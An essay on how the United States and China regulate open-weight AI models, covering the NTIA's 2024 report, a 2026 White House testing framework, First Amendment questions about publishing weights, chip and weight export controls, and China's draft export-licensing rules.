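In 2024 the official US policy was to monitor powerful AI models with public weights before deciding whether to restrict them. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department about the risks of these models, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received 332 comments on the question. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds, and then act if necessary, which might include restricting access. It also recommended measuring how long open models take to match closed ones.

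The NTIA recognised that evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model. This is less of a problem if a closed model has the dangerous ability first, as Mythos Preview did in hacking, because tests on it show what open models may soon be able to do. But GLM-5.3, the open model that followed, has a Chinese developer, so a limit on American releases wouldn't have affected it.

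In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and warnings about cyber security. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List. According to the article, this would effectively have cut Americans off from those developers' technology unless they had a licence. That seems too strong for published weights, because the list mainly controls what people may supply to a listed company, and downloading a file from a public website doesn't supply the company with anything.

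On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing new models. Developers of closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities would voluntarily submit them before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. American open-weight models are exempt for now, but the government may include them if their abilities improve sharply. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, and developers may disagree with officials about what "state-of-the-art" means. The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure, since open-weight models are the ones nobody can repair after release.

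Congress has been more interested in promoting American open models than in restricting them. In early September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would require the government to issue regular public notices about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper calls this a double standard.

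By November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, but it wasn't clear whether it had much support. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in July that the government could impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies found to have stolen from American models through distillation, but according to Reuters the government had not done so. Rogin and Frankel found in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that most officials saw the models as a threat but didn't agree on what to do. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told them that the United States had to compete in open models.

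The November House report also recommended building American alternatives, which Uren thinks is its best idea. He finds its account of the dangers vague. The committees warned that the risks were increasing and that ordinary security tests might miss them, but both warnings apply to any AI system. DoorDash, one of three companies the committees studied, told them that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. These precautions would be sensible with an American model too.

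### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", where people need official permission before they publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that a licensing system should include First Amendment safeguards either way.

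The best precedent for treating weights as speech is a case about encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption source code on the internet, and Daniel Bernstein sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a new decision.

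Bernstein's argument is harder to make for weights, because nobody reads a file of 816 billion numbers to learn the author's ideas. The panel itself said that not all software is expressive. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and others study them.

A court might also accept that weights are speech and still allow a restriction on what they do. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. It agreed that computer code can be speech, but found that the order targeted the program's function, not any message. A ban on publishing a model that helps people build biological weapons could survive on similar grounds, but a ban on models that express Chinese political views would be much harder to defend because it would target a message.

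Vagle's advice to include the protections anyway is sound, because without them a court might strike down the whole system just when the government needed it. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. The censor may delay a film only briefly, must go to court to ban it and prove its case there, and the court must decide quickly.

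Under this approach, an agency might have 30 days to test a model before its weights are released. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish them. To block the release, the agency would have to show a judge evidence of the danger, in private if the details would help an attacker. The licensing criteria would also have to be clear enough to prevent officials from refusing licenses arbitrarily. The August framework would be a poor basis for a compulsory system because its text is unpublished and its phrase "state-of-the-art" is disputed.

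These protections have drawbacks. Testers may need more than 30 days to find out what a hostile fine-tuner could do, and a judge who isn't a biologist would have to evaluate the results. But without these protections, the developer would have to trust officials who can put off a decision.

### What export controls can reach

Export law already lets the US government require licences for sending some technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks from open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

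Governments can restrict access before a model exists by controlling the chips needed to build it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting remote access abroad to American chips they may not buy, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports. Suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

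At the H100 speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 330 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take about 88 days to reach Hacker's 10^24 FLOP and 24 years to reach 10^26. Newer chips are faster, but training a leading model at such a data centre would still be very slow. The limit would not affect models that Chinese companies have already trained, or will train on chips they already have.

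A government can also act after training, while the developer still holds the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required export licences for the weights of some closed models. Gomes points out that the rule exempted published weights, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further in one respect, because it covered foreigners who used the company's hosted models without receiving the weights.

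After publication, export controls can affect only what surrounds the weights, such as chips, cloud services and companies with something to lose.

American export regulations generally don't apply to software that its owner has made public without restricting how people pass it on. In the hospital example, the regulations mostly wouldn't apply if the university published its medical model for anyone to download and share, but they would if it sent the weights only to approved hospitals and forbade them to share the files. Most such restricted models need no licence today, but if the government brought back a rule like the one of January 2025, a gated download could be harder to offer abroad than an open one.

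### China's export proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published draft rules that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The rules would ban the export of some, such as AI-driven tools that write and modify malicious code, and require a licence for others, including the weights and source code of the most advanced models.

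According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any one of these criteria:

| Criterion | Chinese models that meet it |
| --- | --- |
| At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute | No released model; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

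The last criterion could cover many models, because they could qualify through overall performance, skill at a particular job, how much people use them, safety or how efficiently their developers trained them. News reports disagree about the role of training on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security if leaked. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as an additional condition, but *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists it as a separate reason for control. If it is an additional condition, the rule would cover far fewer models.

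China's commerce ministry said that exports through open release would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as the company reported them. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as would foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an API or an app. Installing a covered model for a customer abroad would count as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installation on a cloud that the Chinese company owns, would get an automatic licence. The Chinese technology news site ITHome published the ministry's full answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

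The strictest treatment therefore applies when a company gives its weights to a chosen foreign customer, an arrangement between hosting a model and publishing it. The United States and China also disagree about hosted access. The Commerce Department treated it as an export in June, while the Chinese ministry would not regulate it.

Until the final rules take effect, companies must register these exports in advance. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to state media quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续*. The consultation ran until 15 November.

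### What it would mean for users abroad

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect because copies would stay online.

Organisations that build on open Chinese models can keep the versions they have, but their access to later versions is less certain. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. In the United States, the company behind the programming tool Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Beijing stopped approving open releases, these developers would have to stay on an ageing model or rebuild their products on another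 company's. Smaller organisations that can't afford to rebuild would suffer most.

Automatic approval makes this unlikely for now, but officials can change how they treat applications more easily than they could create a licensing system from nothing. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke similarly reads the proposal as a sign from Beijing that it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

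Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains why Beijing has allowed open-weight releases to continue. The releases put Chinese technology into products around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models, so it helps if other people run the models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the state already monitors the internet closely, but he thinks cyber attacks on Chinese interests might.

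### A gate in one country

American restrictions on access to open weights would not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally capable model. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues against restricting American developers because foreign models will remain available regardless. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* similarly argues against cutting Americans off from foreign models, because researchers elsewhere would go on improving them.

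Both arguments are strong objections to a purely American rule for models that others already match. They are weaker for a model that is ahead of all the open ones, because restricting access in one country can still delay the spread of its capabilities by several months.

Trivium China's July podcast *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* described Beijing moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad and Washington moving to limit their use in the United States. If both succeeded, American companies would lose access to Chinese models, and users in other countries would depend more on Beijing's permission. Neither measure would stop anyone from publishing a dangerous American model or circulating a dangerous Chinese one inside China.

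China and the United States have some common ground. The Chinese draft uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law on advanced models, and the ministry says it wants to keep tools for attacking infrastructure away from terrorists and criminals. But a shared compute threshold would miss the models that have caused the most concern so far. GLM-5.3 has fewer than 2 trillion weights, and no released Chinese model has reached 10^26 FLOP. To set a common limit, the two governments would need to agree on tests of what a model can do and trust each other's results.

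The United States and China would have to do this while using export law against each other's companies. On 17 November, the day after the new American chip rules, China's foreign ministry said the rules broke agreements between the two countries and promised "necessary measures" in response.
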